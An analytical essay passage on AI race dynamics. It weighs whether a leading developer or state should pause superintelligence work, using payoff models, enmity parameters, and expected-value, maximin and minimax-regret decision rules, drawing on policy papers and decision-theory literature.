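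Amodei's hope for an extra year or two is closer to this than to Plan C, though he is more optimistic about what that time would achieve. Neither of them has much evidence, since nobody has aligned a superintelligent system. But how long a leader should pause depends on how much the extra time would achieve. A leader with a six-month lead should take two months if that would remove most of the danger, but two months may change very little if the work needs five years.

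*AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, therefore recommends a much longer slowdown. In its plan, the United States and China agree to slow down together and inspect each other's data centers, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team thinks people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready but cannot prevent it.

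Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that even this budget runs out. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, as the Iran nuclear deal did after barely two years. Each country could also hide about 1.5% of its chips, and the team calculates that a secret project using them would need somewhat more than a decade to become decisive. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous AI easier to build in places that inspectors can't find. Alexander concludes that the two countries should finish the work within a decade or two, going as fast as they safely can.

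The team puts the chance of something like this plan happening at 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Without such an agreement, a leader that shares his view of alignment has only the few months of its lead, which it expects to be too little time.

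## The case for slowing even if the lead may be lost

A leader that expects a few months to be too little time could decide to keep going slowly even if a rival passes it. If the rival's AI is safe, the leader is worse off, perhaps much worse, but it still exists and may recover. No one would recover from a large enough disaster, and it would also harm people who had no part in the race. Racing makes a disaster more likely because developers with a rival close behind have less time to check their work.

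Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote an extreme statement of this view by the physicist Arthur Compton. Discussing the fear that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite preference. Anyone with an enmity (e) below 1 agrees with Compton that disaster is worse than a rival's victory, though perhaps by much less than he thought.

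A leader may also be wrong about what it would win. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The fact that other cities are doing this is no reason to want the biggest horse. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, calculates that if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of disaster is enough to make building superintelligence a bad bet when the rival has stopped. If a disaster is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough.

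Slowing is harder to justify if the rival carries on. In the worked example, racing is worth 0.80, and at e = 0.5 even a perfectly safe win by the rival is worth only 0.50. A leader with that e should let a rival win only if the rival is at least twice as likely as the leader to avoid disaster. That could happen if a close race were very dangerous and the rival would be careful once it had no competition, but it is a lot to hope for. At e = 0.1, the rival would need to be only about 11% more likely to avoid disaster. Most published arguments for restraint are therefore arguments that the rival could be persuaded to slow down too.

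### How a race could defeat its own purpose

Supporters of a race assume that the first state to build superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman grant these assumptions without defending them, and argue that anyone who accepts them should be afraid of racing.

For the advantage to be decisive, the new system must improve very quickly, or other states would keep up, and it must be able to overcome nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed rival that understood this would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid that danger, and none of them helps the case for racing:

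- The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the leader would have no need to race either.
- The leader might hide its progress. But a project that needs huge data centers is hard to hide.
- The rival might expect to win. But then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

A leader that avoided a war would still have to control what it had built. A system able to defeat any army would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. The sudden improvement that makes the advantage decisive would also leave them little time to develop new controls, and the race would push them to spend that time on capabilities instead. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over its rivals, so a democratic country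 might not remain democratic.

The danger of war is the least certain part of this argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. The argument would not apply to a government that expected AI to bring large but gradual military gains, but such a government would have less reason to race.

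Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, the same kind of coordination problem that Fudenberg and Koh describe between firms. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. This is why they think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

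How much a state must trust its rival before holding back depends heavily on the payoffs. At one stage of *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a state a payoff of 3 if both states hold back or if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. A state then loses nothing by racing against a restrained rival and gains by racing against one that races, so the slightest doubt about the rival's restraint favors racing. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers and argue that cooperation has further benefits. But restraint is the better choice only with those benefits or a good chance of influencing the rival.

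Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety concerns whom the LessWrong post quotes at length, objects that nuclear deterrence doesn't carry over to AI. He argues that a state that holds back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built and aligned a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman answer that satellites can detect large data centers. They admit that detection would work less well if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

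They also give an example in which restraint fails. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers as bad as extinction, so it builds. An agreement that brought the chance of China building below 10% would reverse the decision. A low enough e would too. If China's system also carried a 10% risk and the status quo counted as no loss, the United States should hold back at any e below about 0.44. But Katzke and Futerman never advise a state to hold back against a rival it knows is racing.

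### When a self-interested leader would pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a case where a leader might slow down even if it could lose its lead. Two states each choose once whether to race or pause. Each state values its own safe win at 1 and its rival's safe win at 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. In a disaster, each state loses C, which can be greater than 1. Pausing has a safety level of 1, meaning no risk of disaster. Racing has a safety level (s) of 0.85, meaning a 15% risk of disaster if the racer wins.

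In the model, the chance of winning depends on the capability gap (Δ) and technological uncertainty (σ). If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 on it, so a frontrunner that starts 0.2 ahead still leads by 0.05 if it pauses and the other state races.

Let L be the frontrunner's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. The frontrunner does better by pausing in these cases:

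- If the rival pauses: C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × L − 1
- If the rival races: C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × L − 1

The formulas give these minimum values of C:

| Situation | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| No gap, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| No gap, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| No gap, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Gap of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Any | 1.4 |

In the first row, both states race if a disaster is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

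With a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner pauses even against a racing rival once C reaches 1.4. The state behind still races until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners gives it a chance to overtake. Above that level, it prefers to pause once the frontrunner does. So in this model, a clear leader that fears disaster enough can pause first and expect its rival to follow, if the rival fears disaster as much.

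The enmity in the worked example corresponds to e = W/(1 + C). Against a racing rival, a leader should pause only if its e is at most about 0.10 when it has no gap, or about 0.43 when it has a gap of 0.2. A government that fears its rival's victory nearly as much as disaster would race in either case.

In the model, the objection that one state's restraint changes who takes the risk without reducing it is mostly right when the leader has no real lead, but mostly wrong when the lead is clear. With σ = 0.1, if two equal states are racing and one pauses, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, while the total risk of disaster falls only from 15% to about 12%. If a frontrunner with a gap of 0.2 pauses instead, its chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%, and the total risk falls to just under 6%.

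These results depend on the generous assumption that a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first, and that its system is then perfectly safe. If Kokotajlo is right that alignment might take years, a short pause would provide much less safety than that. The model also uses the same number, 0.15, for the risk from racing and the speed advantage from racing. Lowering the risk to 5% would therefore also cut the speed advantage to a third, and the minimum C for pausing alone in the first row would fall from 8.9 to 5.2. Making racing safer would make pausing alone easier to justify, which seems wrong.

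Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one side always succeeds. A higher σ only lowers decisiveness, which is how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning, so the result depends less on capability and speed. Both states also know the gap between them exactly. Roussel and colleagues expect that uncertainty about the gap would make a mutual pause stable in more cases, but they leave that for future work. A leader can therefore use their model to decide what to do only if it knows its lead.

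The authors also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite polls, open letters, safety summits and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded. Two of the authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which organized some of those letters and has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe.

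### If the race is close

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its r1 model in early 2025, many Americans concluded that the United States had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025) drew the opposite conclusion in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, a commentary on the Institute for Law and AI's website. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. Someone with a head start of nine and a half miles should run, but two people at the starting line should agree to cancel the race.

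Suppose winning a race counts as 1, losing as −1 and canceling it as 0. Running is worth 0.9 on average to someone with a 95% chance of winning, but 0 to someone with an even chance, whose risk of losing is 50% rather than 5%. For a leader unsure of its lead, this reverses the argument for racing as a precaution, because the leader should want a truce more when its lead is more likely to be small.

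But the competitors must be able to call off the race. If they can't, Goldstein and Salib say, they should "run like mad". To make calling it off possible, Goldstein and Salib suggest a laboratory run jointly by the United States and China, with enough openness about other top models that neither country fears a secret race. No such laboratory exists, and a leader whose lead is disappearing has little time to negotiate one.

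They also consider whether each further step ahead might be worth more than the last, as it could be if AI speeds up its own development. In that case, they answer, the first steps away from a tie are worth the least, and the rival can match them. This answer is less reassuring if the rival's progress is secret, because the leader may not know there is anything to match.

The footrace analogy leaves out the danger of running. The runner with the long head start would have a good reason to walk if running might kill both runners.

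### If the race has no finish line

In the Lawfare article *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) agree that an American lead is worth having but deny that it justifies every sacrifice. They argue that neither country can win for good without conquering or permanently disabling the other. They would weigh the benefits of AI rules against their drawbacks, as governments do with rules for drugs or cars, instead of treating every delay as a defeat.

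They also doubt that racing makes a lead much longer, because knowledge leaks to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining its methods. Competitors learned from the release alone that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models. Such leaks could also help a leader that slowed down and fell behind to catch up, so losing the lead might be less serious than it sounds.

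Some leads do last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips, where a few producers have stayed ahead because the manufacturing is hard to copy. The lack of a finish line isn't decisive either, since Anthropic doesn't expect one and still wants a large American lead.

A superintelligence that kept improving itself might end the race by giving its developer a lasting lead. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because improvements usually get harder and progress also depends on hardware and electricity. They published this argument in May 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei describes. They concede that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but call building it before anyone can reliably align it "collective suicide with extra steps". That objection depends on how dangerous superintelligence is, so it would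 hold even if the lead did last.

### What must be true of the rival

Anthropic gives the usual reply to calls for restraint, which is that less careful developers would then set the pace. *If 'bad guys' don't pause, do you?* (Remmelt, 2026) sets out the premises behind this reply, including that some developers would carry on even if it led to everyone's death, and that they would do so whether or not the careful ones paused.

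The rival must also be able to finish without copying the leader. Chinese companies might not be able to, if Kokotajlo is right about how much they copy.

Nobody has good evidence that the rival would race even if the leader slowed. *Against racing to AGI* argued in 2025 that governments were spending relatively little on frontier AI and that many leading models had open weights, which would be unlikely in a real race between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China still isn't clearly racing toward superintelligence, but warns that it may start if it thinks the United States is. But Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion in investments. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, claims that China wants AI arms control because it intends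 to cheat while the United States obeys the rules. If so, a promise from China would be worth little without inspections, but China would not necessarily race at full speed regardless of what the United States did.

The reply also depends on the rival staying careless. A leader that slows down could share its safety research with its rivals, who would have a reason to use it because no government wants to lose control of its own AI. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would help a rival that lacked the knowledge, but it wouldn't help if the rival already had the knowledge and ignored it, and the more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one would. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at AGI, though few of them could have afforded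 to build a frontier model.

Finally, the leader's care has to make a difference. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that it may not. If a smart enough AI can solve alignment, any new leader will use one, since even a ruthless company wants to control its own systems. If alignment is extremely hard, it doesn't matter which company leads, because any of them would fail. The argument for racing is strongest between these extremes, where a careful developer would probably succeed and a careless one would probably fail. A leader that races for this reason has to believe that it would still be the careful one, even though racing leaves it less time to be careful.

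## What expected-value, worst-case and least-regret rules tell the leader

Two leaders could agree on how dangerous AI is, how careful their rivals are and how much a pause would help, and still make opposite choices because they follow different rules for deciding under uncertainty. Decision theorists call each possibility the leader can't rule out a state of the world, and the worked example has two, a wide lead and a narrow one. Racing is worth 0.80 in both, while pausing is worth 0.95 if the lead is wide and 0.40 if it is narrow.

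Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, describes three rules that have drawn much attention:

- Expected value: give each state a probability, average each option's value over the states, and choose the option with the highest average.
- Maximin: look only at the worst value each option could have, and choose the option whose worst value is least bad.
- Minimax regret: in each state, measure how far each option falls short of the best one. This shortfall is the option's regret. Choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

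Only the expected-value rule needs a probability for each state. If one option is at least as good as another in every state and better in some, nearly everyone agrees on choosing it. Otherwise, Manski says, there is no clearly best way to choose. The leader faces this second case whenever enmity (e) is above zero, because pausing is better if its lead is wide and racing is better if its lead is narrow.

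### How sure the leader has to be

Let q be the probability that the lead is wide. On average, pausing is worth 0.95 × q + 0.40 × (1 − q), or 0.40 + 0.55q. Racing is worth 0.80 whatever q is. The two are equal when q = 0.40/0.55, which is about 73%. This is the threshold confidence (q*), above which pausing has the higher expected value. In general, when racing is worth the same with either lead:

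q* = (racing − pausing with a narrow lead) / (pausing with a wide lead − pausing with a narrow lead)

The top of the fraction is what the leader loses by pausing when its lead is narrow, and the bottom is that loss plus what it gains by pausing when its lead is wide. In the example, the possible loss is 0.40 and the possible gain is 0.15, so the leader needs odds of at least 40 to 15 that its lead is wide to justify pausing.

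The threshold varies with e and with how much safety the pause buys. In this table, racing always carries a 20% risk of disaster, as does the rival's system:

| Risk of disaster after a successful pause | q* at e = 0.1 | q* at e = 0.5 | q* at e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 62% | 89% | 94% |
| 5% | 35% | 73% | 83% |
| 1% | 30% | 68% | 79% |

If a pause would bring the risk down to 5%, a leader that is 60% sure of a wide lead should therefore pause at e = 0.1 and race at e = 0.5. Better safety research lowers the threshold, but with diminishing effect. Cutting the risk after a pause from 5% to 1% lowers the threshold by only about five points, because most of the benefit comes from reaching 5%.

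Even at e = 1, the threshold for a pause that cuts the risk to 5% is 84%, so a very hostile government should still pause if it is 90% sure that its lead is wide enough. If the "clear evidence" standard in Anthropic's policy meant 95% confidence, it would be stricter than any threshold in the table.

### The worst case and the largest regret

*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) traces maximin to the statistician Abraham Wald. In the example, the worst value of racing is 0.80 and the worst value of pausing is 0.40, so a leader using maximin races. It would race at any e above zero, because pausing with a narrow lead is then worth less than 0.80.

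A leader using maximin would race whatever it learned about its rivals, as long as a narrow lead remained possible. Savage (1954), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, made this objection to maximin with the example of a ladder that might be defective. Replacing the ladder costs 1 unit. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Someone who only wants to avoid the worst result will throw the ladder away, even after extensive tests suggest that it is sound.

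Savage proposed the version based on regret. In the example, the largest regret is 0.15 for racing and 0.40 for pausing, so the leader races under this rule too. But the regret of pausing with a narrow lead is 0.80 × e, where e reflects how much the leader minds its rival's victory. If e is less than about 0.19, this regret falls below 0.15 and the leader should pause.

Minimax regret requires no probabilities, but with only two options and two states, it leads to the same choice the leader would make if it thought a wide lead and a narrow lead were equally likely. At e = 0.19 the threshold confidence is 50%.

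Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) recommend minimax regret to elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. The head of an AI company might like it for the same reason. Savage preferred the word "loss" to "regret", partly because "regret" suggests that people find out what they missed. A leader that raced and came to no harm might never learn whether it could have paused safely.

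Savage also allowed the chooser to pick at random. If the leader paused with a probability of 27% and raced otherwise, its average regret would be 0.11 whichever state was true, which is lower than the 0.15 it risks by always racing. Few people would want a company to choose at random when a catastrophe is possible, and Savage gave an everyday example that makes the rule look odd. Someone following it would flip a coin if offered an even bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970, although almost anyone at the time would have bet against it.

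Savage defended the least-regret rule only as a rule of thumb for cases where the largest possible regret is small. It is not small here, since 0.11 on the example's scale is as bad as adding eleven percentage points to the risk of disaster. By 1971, when he wrote the preface to a new edition, he counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

### What happens when the danger is also unknown

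Each 0.80 in the example already averages in a 20% chance of disaster. The table therefore assumes that the leader knows the chance of disaster but not the size of its lead. Many people would say the opposite is true.

Suppose the leader treats the danger as an unknown fact about the technology. The technology might be safe if raced, meaning that even a hurried developer would avoid disaster. It might be safe only if slowed, meaning that a developer would avoid disaster if it paused but not if it hurried. Or it might be unsafe anyway. For now, assume that the same case applies to the leader and its rival, and that the rival races.

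| State | Value of racing | Value of pausing | Regret of racing | Regret of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe if raced, lead wide | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe if raced, lead narrow | 1 | 1 − e | 0 | e |
| Safe only if slowed, lead wide | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe only if slowed, lead narrow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe anyway, either lead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% for the three kinds of technology give the same example as before. Racing works out at 0.80, and pausing at 0.95 or 0.40, so the choice under the expected-value rule doesn't change and q* is still 73%.

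Maximin no longer favors racing, because both options can now end in disaster and so have a worst value of 0. Under minimax regret, the largest regret from racing is 1, which occurs when the leader had time to make the technology safe and didn't use it. The largest regret from pausing is e, which occurs when the rival wins safely. The leader should therefore pause at any e below 1, whereas under the original description it would have raced at e = 0.5.

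The least-regret answer changes again if the rival's system can fail where the leader's would not. The leader might then pause with a narrow lead, and a careless rival might cause a disaster that the leader would have avoided by racing. The regret of pausing in that case is 1, the same as the largest regret of racing, so the rule no longer favors either option. This is Anthropic's argument about less careful developers, put in terms of regret, and it cancels the case for pausing under this rule without making a case for racing.

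A leader using maximin might also ask why it should count states in which the technology is unsafe whatever it chooses. Puppe and Schlag show that the usual formal conditions behind maximin don't always require attention to the worst state. If every possible result in one state is worse than every possible result in the others, a rule that ignores that state satisfies the same conditions. The leader's problem doesn't fit this exactly, since racing can also end in 0 when pausing would have worked. If the leader still drops the states in which both options end in 0, the worst value of racing remains 0 and the worst value of pausing becomes 1 − e, so it pauses. The two options tie again if the rival's system can fail on its own.

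### Can a rule avoid depending on the description?

The Laplace rule, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, assigns equal probabilities to all the states, so its result depends on how the leader divides them. With one wide state and one narrow state, q is 50% and the leader races at e = 0.5. If the leader splits the wide state into leads of three, six and twelve months, there are three wide states and one narrow one. This raises q to 75%, just above the threshold, so the leader pauses even though it has learned nothing new.

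Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that this is a problem for every plausible rule. He starts with two options worth (2, 1) and (1, 2) in two states, neither of which seems more likely than the other. A reasonable person should be indifferent between them. If splitting the second state in two makes no difference, the person should also be indifferent between (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). A third option, (2, 2, 1), just rearranges (1, 2, 2), so the person should be indifferent between those two as well, and therefore between (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1). But (2, 2, 1) is better in the second state and equal in the others, so the person should prefer it.

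The assumptions cannot all hold, and Gustafsson rejects the one that says splitting a state makes no difference. This kind of splitting doesn't change what maximin and minimax regret recommend, but neither rule always prefers an option that is never worse and sometimes better. Their recommendations also still depend on how the problem is described, as the previous table shows, because it matters whether the leader averages over the danger or treats it as unknown.

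Under minimax regret, adding an option that the leader rejects can also change its choice between the other options. In the original example with e = 0.2, the largest regrets are 0.15 for racing and 0.16 for pausing, so the leader races. Suppose we add a much longer pause, worth 0.98 with a wide lead but only 0.50 with a narrow one, because the rival would finish so far ahead that the leader lost all influence. The leader rejects this option because its regret is 0.30 if the lead is narrow. But the option raises the best possible value with a wide lead, which increases the largest regret of racing from 0.15 to 0.18. The largest regret of ordinary pausing is still 0.16, so the leader now chooses that instead of racing.

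Savage discussed this objection, which the statistician Herman Chernoff had raised, and agreed that it would be absurd to switch from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also had goose. He thought the switch less strange for a committee, whose members might compromise on duck. But in an AI company, whoever draws up the list of options could steer the decision by adding a proposal that nobody will accept.

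In *Games Against Nature* (1951), the mathematician John Milnor compared the rules by listing the conditions each one meets. In Puppe and Schlag's version of his results, adding an option never changes how maximin ranks the existing ones. Under minimax regret, this holds only if the new option isn't the single best one in any state. The long pause was the best option with a wide lead, so adding it could change the ranking. A leader can avoid this problem by using maximin, but then no amount of evidence short of certainty would persuade it to pause.

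### Precaution in both directions

An AI leader could see racing as a precaution in case its lead is small, or pausing as a precaution in case the technology is dangerous. Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, regulators should restrict an activity that might be harmful even if nobody has shown that harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the principle leads "in no direction at all", because every course, including doing nothing, creates some risk. This objection clearly applies to the leader, since racing and pausing both carry risks and the principle would rule out both.

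Sunstein argues that the principle seems useful anyway because people look at only some of the risks. They dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain, and they overlook how the rest of a system will respond. An AI company might show the first bias by working harder to keep its lead than to reduce the risk of disaster. People who want it to pause might make the second mistake by forgetting what its rivals could do in the meantime.

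The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to say when the worst case should decide. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes his example of a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, while the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, it seems sensible to take the second. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner recommends maximin only under three conditions:

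- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

He adds that the threats must be realistic, and Hopster says that all scholars working on the principle seem to agree. So the leader can't justify racing merely because nobody has proved that it has no secret rival.

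Precautionary racing fits Gardiner's conditions badly. In the original example, the minimum that racing guarantees is a 20% chance of disaster, and the leader gives up a reduction of that chance to 5%. Anyone who took the danger seriously would care about that reduction. A pause by the leader alone doesn't fit well either, because it guarantees nothing if the rival carries on. The conditions come closest to supporting a pause that everyone joins, which would at least guarantee that nobody builds the dangerous system while it lasts. But people who expect AI to cure diseases would not consider the benefits lost during a long pause small, and Sunstein makes the same point about using regulation to eliminate AI's worst cases.

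*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that such a list could work, arguing that a few different practices match people's intuitions about precaution better than any single principle.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, rejects maximin. He imagines a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to fly there. Since the plane might crash, someone using maximin must refuse the Chicago job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the job. Harsanyi calls it extremely irrational to base a choice entirely on an unlikely misfortune. He accepts that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but only when its choice is about as good on average as the expected-value rule's.

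The leader can be in the New Yorker's position. Suppose it is 99.9% sure its lead is wide and hardly minds its rival winning (e = 0.01). Pausing is then worth about 0.95 on average, but if the lead is narrow it is worth only 0.792, slightly less than the 0.80 from racing. A leader using maximin would therefore race, accepting four times the necessary risk of disaster to avoid a 0.1% chance of losing 0.008.

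Sunstein replies that objections like Harsanyi's assume the chooser can assign probabilities. Under what he calls Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how probable each one is. Harsanyi's traveler knows that planes rarely crash, and the leader in the last paragraph knows that its lead is almost certainly wide. Without such knowledge, attending to the worst case doesn't require an extreme dislike of risk. Sunstein would still ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what the chooser gives up to avoid it.

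This reply protects maximin in fewer cases than it might seem to. A leader usually knows something about its lead, such as how long rivals took to match its earlier models, so Harsanyi's objection applies to racing for fear of an unlikely rival. The probability of a disaster is much harder to know. But if the leader treats that danger as unknown, racing and not racing can both end in disaster, and maximin can't choose between them. Maximin therefore gives clear advice mainly when the leader can estimate the probabilities, which is when it has the least reason to use the rule.

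In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the maximin rule generally a terrible idea for regulation, but attractive in four kinds of cases. In two of them, the worst outcome is so likely or so bad that ordinary cost-benefit analysis might also recommend eliminating it.

A leader could also have reliable probabilities and still choose to give bad outcomes extra weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* calls this attitude risk-avoidance and distinguishes it from pessimism about unknown probabilities. In the example, the two attitudes could produce opposite choices. A leader that is pessimistic about its lead would race, while one that cares mainly about the chance of disaster would pause, because racing carries a 20% risk and pausing carries between 5% and 20%, depending on how likely the lead is to be wide.

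### Choosing a length instead of yes or no

Much of the conflict between the rules comes from offering the leader only two options. Suppose the lead is equally likely to be anything from three to nine months, as in the budget view, and e is still 0.5. Each month of pause lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points, from 20% with no pause to 5% after six months. If the pause lasts longer than the lead, the rival wins, and its system carries a 20% risk. For simplicity, the leader keeps no reserve.

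A three-month pause lowers the risk to 12.5%, and the leader keeps its lead in every state, so the pause is always worth 0.875. No other length has a higher worst-case value. Its largest regret is 0.075, the extra value the leader could have gained if it had known its lead was at least six months. A fourth month would lower the expected value. It would add 0.025 if the lead held, but there is a one in six chance that it wouldn't, and the leader would then lose 0.475. A three-month pause is therefore best under all three rules. Under the expected-value rule, only a leader with an e below about 0.09 would pause longer.

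Manski describes the option with the smallest maximum regret as uniformly nearest to the best choice across all states. A partial pause is a natural way for the leader to stay near the best choice when it can't tell what that is. Rolling dice would instead leave the company either racing at full speed or stopping for the full six months.

The rules' agreement depends on the three-month minimum lead. Suppose instead that the possible leads follow a bell curve around six months with a standard deviation of three months, so even a lead of a few days is possible. If the leader is already behind, nothing it does changes the winner, so that case can be set aside. Under maximin and minimax regret, the leader races, because any pause could lose the lead. Under the expected-value rule, it pauses for a little under two months, because a lead shorter than that is unlikely and the safety gained in the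 other cases outweighs the possible loss on average.

A leader that uses a worst-case rule needs a way to decide which short leads are too unlikely to count. If it excludes a lead of under a month as too unlikely but still counts a lead of three months, it is already using rough probabilities and might as well use them openly.

### When the probabilities are good enough

The leader only needs to know whether q is above or below q*, not its exact value. Sunstein makes a similar point about what he calls bounded uncertainty, where people know only a range. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators can go ahead without knowing how likely each value in that range is.

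A leader with e = 0.5 should race if its whole range of estimates for the chance of a wide lead is below the 73% threshold, and pause if the whole range is above it. If its analysts put the chance between 40% and 60%, it should race, and a more precise estimate wouldn't change that. At e = 0.1, the threshold is 35%, so the same range is entirely above it and the leader should pause.

The choice is harder when the analysts' range includes the threshold. Suppose they say 60% to 85%. At 60%, pausing is worth 0.73 on average, or 0.07 less than racing. At 85%, it is worth about 0.87, or 0.07 more. The leader could use one of the hybrid rules that Manski mentions, averaging as far as its probabilities allow and then limiting the largest average regret. Here the two regrets are nearly equal, so the rule barely favors either option. But the leader can now lose at most 0.07 on average by choosing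 wrongly, down from 0.40 when it knew nothing. As the range narrows, it matters less which rule the leader follows.

People in the same company may disagree about how likely a wide lead is. Savage suggested a version of minimax regret for groups, in which each member uses their own probabilities to work out the average loss from each option, and the group chooses the option whose largest loss for any member is smallest. If one director thinks a wide lead is 90% likely, that director's average loss from racing is 0.095. If another thinks it is 40% likely, that director's average loss from pausing is 0.18, so the group races because its largest loss is smaller that way. Savage pointed out that the rule ignores how many people hold each opinion, and that members could lie about their probabilities to get their way. Lying could be a serious problem in a company where some people want to race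 and others want to stop.

A range is useful only if it reflects the real uncertainty, which a leader can test by checking how often a rival turned out to be closer than its analysts' earlier ranges allowed. If this happened a third of the time when the analysts gave it a 10% chance, their ranges are too narrow. This record is easier to build for released models than for secret ones, and it may be a poor guide once AI is doing most of the research, but the leader is still better off with it than in complete ignorance.

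No comparable record exists for disasters caused by superintelligence. Sunstein suggests that no one has a basis for putting the probability of AI causing horrific harm within fifty years at 10%, 60% or any other figure. A leader might therefore trust its estimate of q but no estimate of the danger. It can then use expected value to handle uncertainty about its lead and minimax regret to handle uncertainty about the danger.

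Suppose again that the danger is the same for both developers. If the technology is safe even if developed quickly, pausing has an average regret of (1 − q) × e, because the rival might win. If it is safe only if developed slowly, racing has an average regret of q, because the leader would probably have had time to prevent the disaster. Pausing therefore has the smaller maximum regret when q is greater than e/(1 + e). At e = 0.5, the leader needs to be only 33% sure of a wide lead, compared with 73% under the expected-value rule. If the rival's system might fail where the leader's would not, but never the other way round, the threshold is 50% for any value of e.

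The lower figures come from ignoring how likely it is that a pause would help. In the example, there is a 15% probability that the technology is safe only if slowed. If the leader put that probability at 1%, it would race under the expected-value rule unless it was almost certain of its lead, but under the regret rule it would still pause at 33% confidence in its lead. Harsanyi's objection applies again, this time against pausing. A leader that has some confidence that a pause would prevent a disaster at least 15% of the time should use that estimate, even if it can't defend the exact number.

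## Who bears the cost of losing the race and who bears the cost of a disaster

Every decision rule depends on the values the leader puts into it, and those depend on whose losses the leader counts. A company that falls behind loses revenue and influence, and a state may lose some of its security. A disaster would mostly harm people who were never in the race. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people who neither made the decision nor are compensated for it. The usual example is a factory that saves money by letting its smoke drift over a town.

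The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same problem in AI. Many possible harms fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to prevent them.

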